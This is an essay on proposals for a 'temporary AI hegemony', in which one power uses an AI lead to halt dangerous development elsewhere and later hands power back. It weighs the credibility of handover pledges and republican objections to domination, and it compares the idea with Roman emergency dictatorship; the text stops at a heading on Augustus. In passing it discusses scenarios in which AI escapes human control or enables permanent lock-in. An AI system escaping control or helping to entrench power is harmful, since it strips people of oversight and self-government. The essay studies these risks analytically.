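# Temporary AI Hegemony with a Promised Handover, and the Risk That It Becomes Permanent

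## What a temporary AI hegemony is and who has argued for one

A temporary AI hegemony is an arrangement in which one state, coalition or project gains a commanding lead in artificial intelligence, uses that lead to stop dangerous AI development everywhere else, and then returns its power to the rest of the world. No such arrangement exists. Since about 2022, several writers on AI have argued for one or something close to it, and some expect one to come about even if nobody wants it.

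If advanced AI could kill a very large number of people, because its makers lose control of it or because somebody uses it to design a biological weapon, then it does little good for careful countries to hold back while careless ones carry on, so somebody has to restrain them all. An international agreement might do this, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, argues in its *Summary* (2026) for building a worldwide "off switch" for AI development. People who doubt that governments will agree in time want whoever is ahead in AI to enforce the rules through the dangerous period, when advanced AI could cause catastrophe and no lasting protection exists. (Some authors call this the acute risk period.) They want the leader to step down afterward, but it might not.

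### The basic terms

Hegemony is power great enough for one actor to settle the important decisions of all the others, whether or not it formally governs them. If a mill is a town's only large employer, for example, its owner can have this kind of power without holding office, because the council never passes a rule that might make him close the mill.

Everyone else in that town lives under domination, which means being subject to another person's power to interfere at will, whether or not that person uses it. A tenant without a lease may have a kind landlord who has never raised the rent. He could still evict her next month, and because she knows this, she is careful what she says about him.

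An AI hegemon would get its position from a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals and keep that position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), defined this as advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains that believers expect AI systems to take over AI research, so that a small lead widens by itself. They expect the leader then to build weapons and defences good enough to disarm a rival with little loss to itself. Many experts reject this account. Some expect AI to automate many jobs without upsetting the military balance, and others expect nobody to keep control of such systems. If either group is right, there will be no human hegemon, even a temporary one.

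Lock-in is a state of affairs so stable that later people have almost no chance of changing it. Railway gauge is a mild case. Trains still run on the track width that long-dead engineers chose, because changing it would mean relaying the whole network. A government could be a much worse case. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), advanced AI could let a regime entrench itself, and a global government without competitors might keep the same constitution for an extremely long time.

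A credible commitment is a promise that others have good reason to believe, because keeping it will still be in the promiser's interest or breaking it will be impossible. For example, a pawnbroker can lend to a stranger because he holds her watch as collateral. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) uses the term "commitment device" for anything that makes a promise credible. Soft devices, such as penalties, change what the promiser stands to gain or lose. Hard devices remove an option altogether, as when a general burns his boats so that his army can't retreat.

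### The commitment problem

A handover pledge is a promise by a ruling power to give up its special powers at a stated date or under a stated condition. Such a pledge is hard to enforce by the time it comes due. If ten villages face a flood, one might offer to take charge of everybody's boats and guns until the water goes down. It needs the consent of the other nine, so it promises to give everything back, and it may well mean it. But once the water goes down, it has all the boats and guns, and the others can no longer punish it for breaking its promise.

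The pledge to hand over power holds only if, when the handover is due, the ruler would lose more by breaking the pledge than by giving up power. It doesn't matter how much the ruler would have lost at the time of the promise. Sincerity isn't enough either, because the person who made the pledge may have died by then or lost office to someone who promised nothing.

The founders of OpenAI faced a small version of this in 2017, while they were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise money for their research. OpenAI (2024), which was by then fighting Elon Musk in court, says he demanded majority equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive. He had also told his colleagues that he did not want to control the final AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do). Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, replied in an email that Musk's conduct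 in the negotiation had shown that absolute control was extremely important to him (quoted in Futurism, *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good*).

Sutskever and his colleague Greg Brockman then told Musk that they objected to creating "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to" when other structures would avoid that possibility, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives*. They did not ask him for a firmer assurance. OpenAI was able to turn the terms down because Musk did not yet have the control he was asking for.

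### Four questions for any pledge

Most handover pledges sound alike at the level of a slogan. They come apart under four questions.

1. What exactly does the ruler hand over? It might return lawmaking to other countries and keep the military bases, the data centres or a veto over AI research.
2. What is the end condition, that is, the date, event or test that should end the temporary rule? Anyone can check a date, but it may arrive while the danger is still there. A test such as "when the world is safe" fits the purpose better and stretches further.
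3. Who judges that the end condition holds? If the ruler does, the pledge amounts to "until I say so".
4. Who can enforce it?

The fourth is the hardest for an AI hegemon. A decisive strategic advantage means that no outsider can make its holder leave. Enforcement would have to come from inside the hegemon, or from a mechanism it set up before it became so strong.

### The proposals

Of the best-known versions, only Nate Soares's centres on a handover. David Matolcsi sets an end date for part of his arrangement and leaves readers to infer the rest. Dario Amodei's "entente" of democracies includes no promise of a handover, although readers sometimes take it for a temporary measure because it contains the word "temporary".

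Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, responded in 2022 to the objection that no small group should get so much control over the future. He agreed with much of it. He thought a competent worldwide collaboration would be better, but none existed, so the work would fall to whoever was in a position to do it. He argued that this group should do whatever ends the dangerous period and then stop. It should make no lasting decisions about how humanity lives, and should leave the major choices to a process that allows for moral growth. People today would not want to live under permanently fixed Roman morals, and Soares thinks no modern society, including his own, should fix its morals permanently either.

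He is fairly clear on the first two questions. The group hands over the long-run future once the acute danger has ended. He names no judge or enforcer, and relies instead on an argument about character. He argues that a group that manages to align a powerful AI system (to make it do what its makers intend) without killing everyone has shown unusual competence and sanity, and he expects such a group to be willing to step back. He adds that the serious alignment researchers already want to avoid leaving their own mark on the future. This is thin evidence, because it describes researchers in 2022, who held none of the power in question, and is a poor guide to how the ministers, generals and executives who would probably run such an effort would behave.

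MIRI's own staff have since backed a different plan. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) favour an internationally coordinated halt and treat domination by a single country as a scenario to avoid. They rate the risk of a bad lock-in as high if the United States races for unilateral control, and as middling even under the halt they prefer.

Matolcsi, who works at the European AI Office and writes in a personal capacity, based his 2026 argument on a prediction that one country or coalition will probably hold something like a worldwide monopoly on force within the lifetime of people now living. He sees the alternative as an endless cold war in which hostile powers keep building better AI but none gets far enough ahead to disarm the others. The monopoly he has in mind is stronger than American primacy in 2000, when China and Russia still had their nuclear weapons.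 It could come about through victory in a war, or peacefully. He starts from a set of scenarios by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one of them, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China strike a verified deal and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, as 80,000 Hours explains in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Either way, Matolcsi would stop short of superintelligence once there is no rival left to race against. AI systems roughly as capable as very able humans would keep the peace and prevent anyone from building anything smarter, while countries kept their sovereignty in other matters. To guard against stagnation, he suggests fixing deadlines in advance, such as the next step up in AI after 100 years and the first ship to settle another star system after 200, unless 80 per cent of the population votes against it when the time comes. He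 finds the prospect alarming and would much prefer that countries agree to pause earlier.

Those dates end the pause in AI development but not the monopoly on force, which is what makes the arrangement a hegemony. For the treaty version, Matolcsi suggests only that the AI enforcers might stand down if all the major powers agreed. Requiring unanimity protects weaker members against one power that wants to break out and resume AI development, but it also lets any single power, including the strongest, keep the arrangement going forever by refusing. If the monopoly came from a war, "all the major powers" might mean the victor alone, and in that case he hopes the victor will be magnanimous. He also recognizes that the enforcing AI systems must be too strong for any member to switch off if the peace is to be stable, and that this strength would also obstruct anyone who later wants to end the arrangement.

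In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, by securing its chip supply, developing quickly and denying key resources to its adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority as pressure and offer a share in AI's benefits to countries that support it, until even its worst adversaries found it better to stop competing and accept the same offer. In passages quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Amodei hopes that democracies can turn this temporary lead into a "durable advantage" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved and left the United States without an equal. Arena Magazine, in *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, took the essay to envision, perhaps, the long-term hegemony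 of Western democracies, which seems a fair reading.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei writes that a democratic coalition with predominance in AI could contain autocracies as well as defend itself against them. He is more worried than before about the coalition's own members, because AI tools need so few people to run them that a democratic government could turn them on its citizens. He wants a flat prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, which would limit how a hegemon behaves but would not set a date for its hegemony to end. He also warns that AI that improves AI could give the leader a runaway advantage, and concludes that an authoritarian country must not get there first. The same mechanism would make a democratic leader just as hard to dislodge.

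Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, urges the United States and its allies to "lock in" an advantage of 12 to 24 months over China, partly because a large lead would help in talks with China about safety. Anthropic does not call this hegemony, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, might. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he reckons that a couple of years' lead on superintelligence would mean complete dominance. Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and describes an ongoing contest instead, which leaves no event after which the lead would no longer be needed.

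Under Aschenbrenner's plan, an American-led alliance would enforce safety rules on the rest of the world. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would offer China a deal that included non-interference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits. China would have to rely on a promise from a country that would soon be able to break it with few consequences. Aschenbrenner writes that anyone holding superintelligence will find it difficult to resist "the terrible temptation" to crush dissent and lock in a grand plan, and he puts his hope in the American constitutional tradition. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States might commit itself not to trample others with its AI, lists verifying such promises among the problems that still need technical work.

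Barnett and Scher based their scenario of an American national project on Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's writing. They ask how such a project would end, but answer largely with further questions, including what the end state looks like and how to avoid authoritarianism. They note that people in power may have to give up that power for the project to change course, and ask what incentives would get them to do so. William MacAskill's proposal for an interim AI project, modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat, goes further towards a planned end.

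Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, objected in 2024 to a part of the entente that comes before any handover, the race to build AGI. He argued that the winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, but a race to AGI is a suicide race, because both sides lose if either one finishes before anybody knows how to control the result. He considers it highly unlikely that anybody will know in time. If the democracies race, he argued, China will too, and both will cut corners on safety. If Tegmark is right, it hardly matters whether the hegemon keeps its promise, since the machines will be in charge. Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that losing control is a real danger but think they can avoid it. If they do, Tegmark's objection no longer applies, but it remains uncertain whether the hegemon will hand over power.

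Tegmark instead proposes pushing ahead with "tool AI", which people can control, and keeping AGI off the market until its makers can give regulators quantitative guarantees of safety, much as drug companies must satisfy the FDA. The ban would at least have an end condition, and regulators rather than the developer would judge whether it had been met. But he also expects the United States and China to strong-arm every other country into adopting such standards once each has them at home, and he sets no date for that pressure to end.

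## Does a promised end make domination more acceptable?

What a ruler's promise to leave is worth morally is a separate question from whether the ruler will keep it. Suppose an AI hegemon is certain to hand over power in ten years. Everybody else still has to live under its domination until then, but most would probably mind it less because they know when it will end. Philosophers disagree about whether they would be right to mind it less.

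### The case for a time limit

The simplest argument that a promised end makes domination more acceptable is that a wrong is less serious if it is shorter. An innocent man who spends a year in prison loses less than one who spends his life there, and a ten-year hegemony takes less from other countries than a permanent one. A fixed date also lets people plan. A man with a year to serve can sublet his flat and tell his employer when he will be back, which he couldn't do if he were held indefinitely.

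A ruler that leaves also gives others the chance to correct its mistakes. If a temporary hegemon bans a harmless line of medical research out of caution, a later government can lift the ban, whereas a permanent hegemon's mistakes last until it notices them itself. But even a short rule can have long effects. An occupying army can break up a country's armed forces in a few months, and the country may spend decades rebuilding them.

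People already accept some temporary domination. A health officer can confine a healthy traveller who sat next to a contagious patient, and a guardian controls an orphan's inheritance until she comes of age. Parliaments give ministers emergency powers after an earthquake, much as the Roman republic gave a dictator command for up to six months. Few people would accept these powers if they were permanent.

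They also put up with it because whoever holds the power answers to someone else. The traveller can ask a judge to release him, the orphan can take her guardian to court over missing money, and the ministers need another vote to extend their powers. If a health officer answered to no court and could decide for himself when to release people, they would fear him however sincerely he promised to let them out. These cases support temporary power under outside control, but an AI hegemon with a decisive strategic advantage would be under no such control.

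John Stuart Mill used guardianship as a model for ruling whole peoples. In a passage of *On Liberty* (1859) that Walford reprints in *On Liberty, Despotism and Suppression*, he withheld his principle of liberty from children and from what he called backward societies, in which "the race itself may be considered as in its nonage", meaning under age. He thought despotism over "barbarians" was legitimate if it aimed to improve them and succeeded. Liberty would apply once they could improve through free and equal discussion. Mill had a real government in mind, since he had worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India.

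On Mill's account, a despot who means well but achieves nothing has no right to rule. But despotism is meant to end when the ruled reach a certain level of ability, and Mill does not say who, apart from the despot, should judge whether they have reached it.

Immanuel Kant allowed delay on different grounds. His 1795 essay *On Perpetual Peace*, in Ian Johnston's 2012 translation, opens with six rules that states must adopt before lasting peace is possible. Three bind at once, while the other three, which scholars call permissive laws, let a state postpone compliance when circumstances require it. One of these forbids a state to acquire another by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift. A state that already holds another in this way may delay restoring the other's freedom, because haste could defeat the purpose of the law. But it may not wait "until doomsday", or until the Greek calends, a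 date the emperor Augustus used to give for his promises, which never came because the Greek calendar had no calends.

Kant allows the delay only to states that made their acquisitions when public opinion everywhere still considered them lawful, and he forbids any new ones immediately. He also allows no delay for three rules, including the one against forcibly interfering in another state's constitution and government. A state that already rules others may therefore wind down its rule with care, but a would-be AI hegemon may not start ruling others on the promise that it will stop later.

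The hegemon could find a better argument in a footnote to the same essay. Kant argues there that a neighbour who lives under no common law with me is a threat just by being nearby, even if he has done nothing, and that I can require him either to join me under a common law or to move away. Nobody can move away from a country that is building dangerous AI, so by this reasoning others could compel it to accept common rules. But the rules would also have to bind the enforcer, because Kant describes legal equality as a relation in which nobody can bind another person without submitting to a law by which that person could bind him in the same way. He wanted a federation of free states rather than one state above the rest, which is closer to a treaty than to a hegemony.

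### A master who promises to free you

The main case against giving much credit for an end date comes from republicanism, a school of political philosophy unrelated to the American party. Its best-known living proponent is Philip Pettit, whose *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* defines freedom as not being subject to the will of another, even a benevolent other. He builds on Isaiah Berlin's image of a person who is free to the extent that the doors in front of her are open. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of the doors whenever he likes. If the doorkeeper leaves them all open, she can walk where she wants, but only because he lets her.

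If the doorkeeper promises to go home at midnight, he has just as much power over the doors until then. A slave whose master promises to free her next year is in the same position. The promise may even tighten his hold on her, because she has something new to lose by annoying him. He then gets a year of extra obedience for a promise he can break without penalty. Pettit counts people as free if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference arising from an imbalance of power. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he again gives the free person priority over the free choice, as Roman writers did. The slave won't have a free person's standing until the year is over, and perhaps not then.

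Light rule doesn't change this either. The entry *Republicanism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a colony whose imperial ruler mostly leaves it alone. The colony revolts successfully, and its new government passes more laws than the empire did. If freedom is only the absence of interference, independence has made the colonists less free, which seems wrong. Joseph Priestley, writing about the American colonies in 1769, pointed out that a power able to make them pay one penny could also make them pay their last. A hegemon able to close any data centre in the world could probably close a parliament too, even if it had promised to interfere only with AI.

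Pettit thinks some domination is worse than other domination, depending partly on how long it lasts. A mugger who gets lucky dominates his victim for a moment, while a husband whose society gives him authority over his wife dominates her for as long as its laws and customs last. A republican can therefore accept part of the argument from arithmetic, that power that will really end soon is less dominating than power that will not. But the mugger couldn't make his power last if he tried, because other people will come down the street, so a hegemon that could stay forever and has promised not to is more like the husband.

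Some critics, including Robert Goodin, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think that republicans are only describing secure non-interference in more obscure language. If they are right, a hegemon that is 99 per cent certain to behave well and then leave has taken very little freedom from anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the republican reply that people can become more secure because their master is kinder or because he has less power over them, but only a reduction in his power makes them freer. A slave who learns to read her master's moods will suffer fewer beatings, but it would be odd to say that she is gaining freedom. This example only partly answers the critics, because she is also safer, and safety may be most of what people want from a hegemon.

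A defender of the hegemon could reply that it should offer a pledge that the countries it dominates can enforce. An example from Pettit, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supports this reply. Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and orders him not to return it without 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can then refuse her a drink tonight, but he isn't her master, because he is following her instructions and answers to her for it. If other countries had the same control over the hegemon that Andrea has over Bob, it could refuse their requests without dominating them.

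How much an enforceable pledge reduces domination depends on what people can enforce and when. Suppose a treaty gave other countries the means to expel the hegemon on 1 January 2040 but no means to restrain it earlier. The hegemon would have some reason to treat them decently in 2039, when they would soon be able to retaliate, but it could still mistreat them if it chose. If they could also stop abuses as they happened, most of the domination would be gone, whatever the end date. The 2003 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes dependence as having no "come-back" against someone else's decision, and a come-back available only from 2040 would do little for someone mistreated in 2031.

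Republicans also disagree about who must control power. Frank Lovett and others hold that power stops being arbitrary once effective, commonly known rules reliably constrain it, while a rival camp holds that the people under the power must control it themselves. A panel of retired judges that could actually remove the hegemon might satisfy Lovett, but it would satisfy his rivals only if the subject countries could choose and replace the judges.

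An AI hegemon can't give others an enforceable pledge without giving up some of its decisive strategic advantage. For example, it might be strong enough to shut down reckless AI laboratories but still depend on other countries for its chips. Those countries would then suffer less domination because they control the chips, and this would be true even if the hegemon had promised them nothing.

### Unready people and dangerous times

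Rulers who ask for temporary power give two different reasons for it, which people often confuse. One is tutelage, the claim that the ruled are not ready to govern themselves. The other is emergency, the claim that the times are too dangerous for ordinary freedom. Only the first is a judgment of people's ability. A driving instructor who won't let a pupil drive alone doubts the pupil's skill, whereas a police officer who closes an icy road stops every driver, however skilled.

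Mill defends despotism as tutelage, and most of what diplomats used to call trusteeship was tutelage too. Bain's *The idea of trusteeship in international society* describes trusteeship as responsibility for the well-being of people whom others consider incapable of directing their own affairs without harming themselves. The historian H. Duncan Hall described it more kindly in 1946, writing that mature nations undertake to help less advanced peoples "to climb the ladder of self-government" (quoted in *Reappraising the Life and Legacy of Jan C. Smuts*).

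William Bain, a scholar of international relations, is the most thorough critic of trusteeship, and he takes its good intentions seriously. Lang's (2004) review summarizes the history in Bain's book *Between Anarchy and Society*. Edmund Burke attacked the East India Company for ignoring the welfare of the Indians it governed. British opponents of slavery wanted to atone to Africa. The Berlin Conference of 1884 turned such feelings into an international principle, and King Leopold of Belgium used its agreements as cover for stripping the Congo of its resources. Bain finds the same moral impulse behind the United Nations administrations in Kosovo and East Timor. He condemns trusteeship outright as "imperial by nature" and incompatible with respecting people simply because they are human.

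Bain (2006), in *In Praise of Folly*, objects to trusteeship by contrasting it with contract. Equals who make a contract agree to its terms, whereas a trustee decides on behalf of a beneficiary and may coerce her, so her consent is not required. Bain also objects that rule by foreigners, once called an affront to human dignity, is now called the protection of human rights. A time limit does not answer these objections, because a people suffers the full insult as soon as another nation classes it as a ward.

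*The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights* (2010) derives human rights from the duties that states owe, as trustees, to everyone subject to their power, including foreigners. One purpose of these duties is to protect people from domination. This is an attractive account of how a hegemon ought to behave. But a private trustee who steals from a trust can be taken to court, and if no court has power over the hegemon, the people under it still depend on its willingness to fulfill its duties.

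Ralph Wilde, an international lawyer, adds in *Using the Master's Tools to Dismantle the Master's House* (2021) that trusteeship historically rested on a racist "standard of civilization", by which Europeans decided who was advanced enough to rule and who needed ruling. He was writing about Israel's occupation of the Palestinian territories, which he considers unlawful. He argues that a people with the right of self-determination is entitled to a prompt end to foreign rule, and that unreadiness is no legal ground for delay. A practical objection is that a ruler who decides when its subjects are ready to govern themselves has a reason to keep finding them unready, because it loses power once they pass.

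None of this counts directly against an honest emergency. The officer on the icy road doesn't insult the drivers or judge which of them are civilized. Even Wilde accepts that a state may occupy foreign territory in self-defence, although this interferes with the residents' self-determination. He requires a real threat of the kind that justifies force, and an occupation that is a necessary and proportionate response to it. Both conditions must hold continuously, and once either fails, the occupier must leave, with or without a peace treaty.

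Other lawyers have been more lenient. Rosalyn Higgins wrote in 1970 that nothing in general international law suggested that an occupation pending a peace treaty was illegal, and Eyal Benvenisti would let an occupier stay while it negotiates in good faith. Wilde replies that if an occupation may continue until there is an agreement, its end would depend on the occupier's consent. His example is Western Sahara, which Morocco controls. The United Nations created a mission in 1991 to hold a referendum on the territory's future. By 2020 it had held none, and the Security Council was calling for a "mutually acceptable" solution, which Morocco would also have to accept. Matolcsi's unanimity rule for standing down the AI enforcers has the same defect.

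By Wilde's standard, an AI hegemon would have to show year after year that the danger was still real and that nothing milder would contain it. It would struggle to do this from the start, because self-defence covers attacks that are happening or about to happen, and the hegemon would mostly be preventing dangers that had not yet arisen. It could also always cite another such danger to justify staying in power. Wilde also complains that the law of self-defence is built around the ruler's security, so the security of the ruled counts only indirectly, but this complaint has less force here because a catastrophe caused by AI would kill the ruled too.

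Bain's objection about consent carries over to emergencies. If countries agree to AI restrictions and can later withdraw, they have something like a contract. If a hegemon imposes the restrictions, it is coercing them, whether its reason is their immaturity or an emergency. Many people would think that a grave enough danger excuses this, but very few would now say the same about immaturity, at least between nations.

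Emergency rule can also turn into tutelage without anybody announcing the change. Suppose that a hegemon takes charge because nobody knows how to control advanced AI. Ten years later, researchers have found a method, but the hegemon doubts that other governments would apply it carefully, so it stays in charge until they are more responsible. Wilde describes a similar drift in occupied territories, where security concerns become standards of governance that a people must meet before it can be free. He notes that in Iraq, the occupying powers and the Security Council tied the end of the occupation to the population's readiness to take over.

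The proposals for AI hegemony combine the two reasons, emergency and tutelage, in different proportions. Soares's relies almost entirely on emergency. Amodei and Aschenbrenner fear both the technology and what autocracies would do with it, and the second fear might remain after the technical problem is solved. One test is whether a plan's end condition would be met if the technical danger disappeared tomorrow and every government stayed the same. If it would not, the plan involves tutelage, and the objections to tutelage apply to it.

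### The break-even sum

Someone who takes the emergency seriously may still think that all these objections are costs, to weigh against the chance of saving a great many lives. A simple sum shows what this commits them to. Let p be the chance that the hegemon keeps its pledge. Hegemony is then worth having only if:

risk reduction × what is at stake > p × (cost of temporary rule) + (1 − p) × (cost of permanent rule)

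The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm and hegemony makes it 5 percentage points less likely, a benefit of 5. Temporary rule does 1 unit of harm, and permanent rule does 50. If p, the chance that the ruler leaves, is 90 per cent, the expected harm from hegemony is 0.9 + 5 = 5.9, which is more than the benefit. If p is 95 per cent, the expected harm is 0.95 + 2.5 = 3.45, and hegemony is worth it. The break-even point is 45/49, or about 92 per cent, so roughly eleven in twelve such rulers would have to leave. If hegemony cuts the risk by 10 points instead of 5, the break-even point falls to 40/49, or about 82 per cent.

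The table gives the break-even point for other assumptions, with temporary rule still costing 1.

| Risk reduction | Permanent rule costs 20 | Permanent rule costs 50 | Permanent rule costs 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| 5 points | 79% | 92% | 96% |
| 10 points | 53% | 82% | 90% |
| 20 points | any chance above 0 | 61% | 79% |

People who think permanent rule by a decent government would be tolerable belong in the left-hand column. The promise matters much less to them, because they should accept hegemony even without a handover if it reduces the risk enough. Those who think a permanent dictatorship would be almost as bad as extinction belong in the right-hand column.

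The length of the temporary rule makes little difference. If the hegemon stays twice as long, doubling the harm of temporary rule from 1 to 2, the break-even value of p in the main example rises only from 92 to 94 per cent. A shorter wrong is a smaller one, but most of the expected harm comes from the possibility that the rule never ends. Raising p from 85 to 95 per cent is worth 4.9 in this example, almost as much as the entire safety benefit of 5. A project that put all its effort into safety and none into making its departure more certain would have its priorities wrong.

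The risk reduction also has to be measured against the best alternative, not against doing nothing. If an international treaty would achieve 4 of the 5 points without a hegemon, hegemony adds only 1. That benefit would at most equal the harm of temporary rule, and only if the handover were certain. Supporters of hegemony and supporters of a treaty therefore disagree largely about whether the treaty would work.

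The would-be hegemon also cannot choose p and the risk reduction separately, because a stronger hegemon can suppress more dangerous projects but is harder to remove. Suppose a hegemon cuts the risk by 10 points and has an 80 per cent chance of leaving. Its expected loss is 10.8 points, which is more than the risk reduction, so it isn't worth having. A weaker hegemon that cuts the risk by only 5 points but has a 95 per cent chance of leaving is worth having, because its expected loss is 3.45 points.

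A republican may reject the sum itself. It gives the same score to two hegemons that are each 95 per cent likely to leave, even if one would leave because it is kind and the other because others can force it out. Under the kind one, everybody else spends the whole period at its mercy, which for Pettit is what makes people unfree. The people who would live under the hegemon also have no say in the sum unless somebody gives them one. The future hegemon is the party most likely to estimate p, and it would be estimating its own trustworthiness.

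Some republicans would go further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rainer Forst has suggested treating non-domination as a side-constraint, a limit on what anyone may do to people even for the sake of good results. Most people think a surgeon is under such a limit, and may not kill one healthy visitor for his organs even to save five patients. If domination is ruled out in the same way, a larger reduction in risk doesn't help the hegemon's case. This position is hard to hold when the alternative might be the death of everyone, including the people whose freedom the constraint protects.

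Republicans who treat non-domination as one good among others can use the same calculation, but they will probably count temporary rule as a greater harm. If the harm is 6 instead of 1, a benefit of 5 can't justify it even when the handover is certain. They also have to count the domination that exists without a hegemon. A company that can risk everybody's life at its own discretion already has a good deal of uncontrolled power, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people without a common system of law live at the whim of whoever is strongest at the moment. They need some protector, and any protector strong enough for the job is strong enough to dominate them. Pettit reports that, for ordinary states, the republican tradition has answered this problem by dividing power under a mixed constitution, so that no single person or body rules, rather than by asking the protector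 to set a date for leaving.

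## Rome: emergency rule with a six-month limit, and how the limit failed

The Roman republic divided power among many officials and expected its emergency rulers to leave office within six months. For about three centuries, nearly all of them did. They held power because of an emergency, and nobody claimed that Romans were unfit to govern themselves.

### How the dictatorship worked

In ordinary years two elected consuls led the state and its armies, and each could veto the other. This kept either from making himself king, but it slowed them down when an enemy was near. The Senate, an advisory body of former officials, would then urge the consuls to name a dictator. One consul made the choice, and he could not name himself. Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, a blog on ancient and military history, counts about 85 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC.

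Each dictator had a stated task, usually a war. Some held elections while the consuls were away fighting, and one enrolled new senators in 216 BC because Hannibal's army had killed so many at Cannae. Custom required a dictator to resign when he finished his task or after six months, whichever came first. The consuls stayed in office under his orders. So did the tribunes, who protected ordinary citizens and could block official acts, but he had no authority over them. He could not make laws alone, though he could ask the citizens' assemblies to pass them.

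Lucius Manlius tested these limits in 363 BC. A consul had made him dictator to hammer a nail into the wall of Jupiter's temple, a ritual against plague, but he began raising troops for a war. The tribunes opposed him, and he resigned before he could march. One of the tribunes prosecuted him the next year.

The most famous dictator is Lucius Quinctius Cincinnatus. In the historian Livy's account, the Aequi, a neighbouring people, had trapped a consul's army in 458 BC, and messengers from the Senate found Cincinnatus on his small farm. He accepted the dictatorship, surrounded the Aequi, freed the army and resigned after about fifteen days. Livy adds that he would have resigned sooner but stayed for the trial of a man who had given false evidence against his son. Cincinnatus, or perhaps a relative, became dictator in 439 BC and resigned after 21 days.

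Livy wrote this more than 400 years later and wanted to give his readers examples of good and bad character. Historians usually accept that Cincinnatus existed and held the office in 458, but question details of the story. The sources for this period mix myth, legend and recorded history, as van den Berge observes in *Roman Dictatorship*, although recent scholars trust Livy more than their predecessors did. The story is better evidence of what later Romans expected from a dictator than of what happened in 458.

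The six-month limit is also doubtful. Marc de Wilde, a legal historian whose work van den Berge summarizes, found that six of the 94 recorded dictators clearly stayed longer, and that no surviving source reports any controversy about this. According to *Dictator* (2022), a review of Mark Wilson's history of the office, Wilson thinks the limit may have bound the first dictators and then lapsed, because they set the example of resigning as soon as the job was done. Only one dictator in 66 cases tried to stay beyond his mandate.

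Dictators may have left office for reasons other than the deadline. In *The Dictator's Trust* (2012), de Wilde argues that *fides*, the duty to be worthy of trust, which Romans worshipped as a goddess, restrained them as much as any formal rule. Devereaux puts more weight on the practical limits on their power. Their soldiers were citizens on temporary service, so a would-be tyrant had only a few months to persuade armed voters to abolish their own assemblies. The consuls and tribunes could also stop cooperating with him. A man who solved a crisis quickly and went home, on the other hand, gained a reputation that he could use for the rest of his career.

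Both explanations are plausible for the early period, and the later history fits Devereaux's better. Romans still honoured *fides* in the first century BC, but by then generals were keeping the same armies for years.

### Sulla and Caesar

After 202 BC the Romans appointed no dictators for about 120 years. Their wars had moved overseas and often lasted longer than a consul's year in office. The Senate therefore extended commands, or sent out proconsuls, who had a consul's powers within one region and no colleague to veto them. Extensions were usually justified, because replacing a general in the middle of a campaign is risky. But soldiers who served under one man for years came to depend on him for plunder, and for land when they went home.

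By 88 BC, Lucius Cornelius Sulla had commanded troops for three years in a row. That year his enemies in Rome took away his next command, a war against King Mithridates in the east, and he marched on the city. According to the ancient historian Appian, all his senior officers except one deserted him, but the soldiers followed, partly because they feared that another army would get the plunder of the eastern war. Sulla then fought that war with the same army and brought it back to Italy in 83 BC for a second civil war. By this time the soldiers needed him to win because, as Devereaux points out, their service might look like a crime against the republic if he lost.

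Sulla took Rome in 82 BC, when one consul was dead and the other had fled. The Senate appointed an interim official whose only job was to hold new elections. Sulla made him propose a law instead, which named Sulla dictator to reform the constitution and set no time limit. The voters approved it under threat, as Sulla's soldiers were killing his opponents by the thousand. The law let him legislate alone, expel senators and ignore the tribunes. With these powers and no time limit, almost nothing could make him leave office against his will.

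But after rewriting the constitution, Sulla gave up the dictatorship, by 79 BC at the latest. He served as an ordinary consul in 80 and then retired. Devereaux thinks he sincerely believed in the republic, and Wilson thinks he was trying to follow the example of the early dictators. Leaving was also fairly safe for him. Many of his enemies were dead, and he had settled tens of thousands of his veterans on confiscated land, which they would probably lose if his opponents returned to power.

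Sulla gave up power, but his departure did not undo the harm. His own former lieutenants began repealing his reforms before he died in 78 BC, but other generals had learned from his example that they could seize Rome with a loyal army and have an assembly make it legal. One of his reforms made this easier by requiring consuls to stay in Italy, so the Senate relied even more on a few men who held special commands abroad for years.

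Julius Caesar commanded a large army in Gaul from 58 to 50 BC and led it into Italy in 49. That year he was dictator for eleven days to hold elections, and in 48 he was appointed again for about a year. In 46 he received the office for ten years, and early in 44 he became *dictator perpetuo*, dictator without end. Suetonius, a later biographer, reports from a source hostile to Caesar that Caesar thought Sulla had not known his ABC when he resigned the dictatorship.

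Many of Caesar's own supporters in the Senate had probably hoped that he would eventually resign, as Sulla had. The permanent title left them less reason to hope than a fixed term had, and Devereaux thinks it spurred on the conspirators who killed Caesar less than two months later. Wilson notes that *perpetuo* could mean "without interruption", so Caesar might have meant to keep his powers only for as long as he saw fit, though for everyone else that would hardly have been better than a life term.

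### Augustus and the ten-year command

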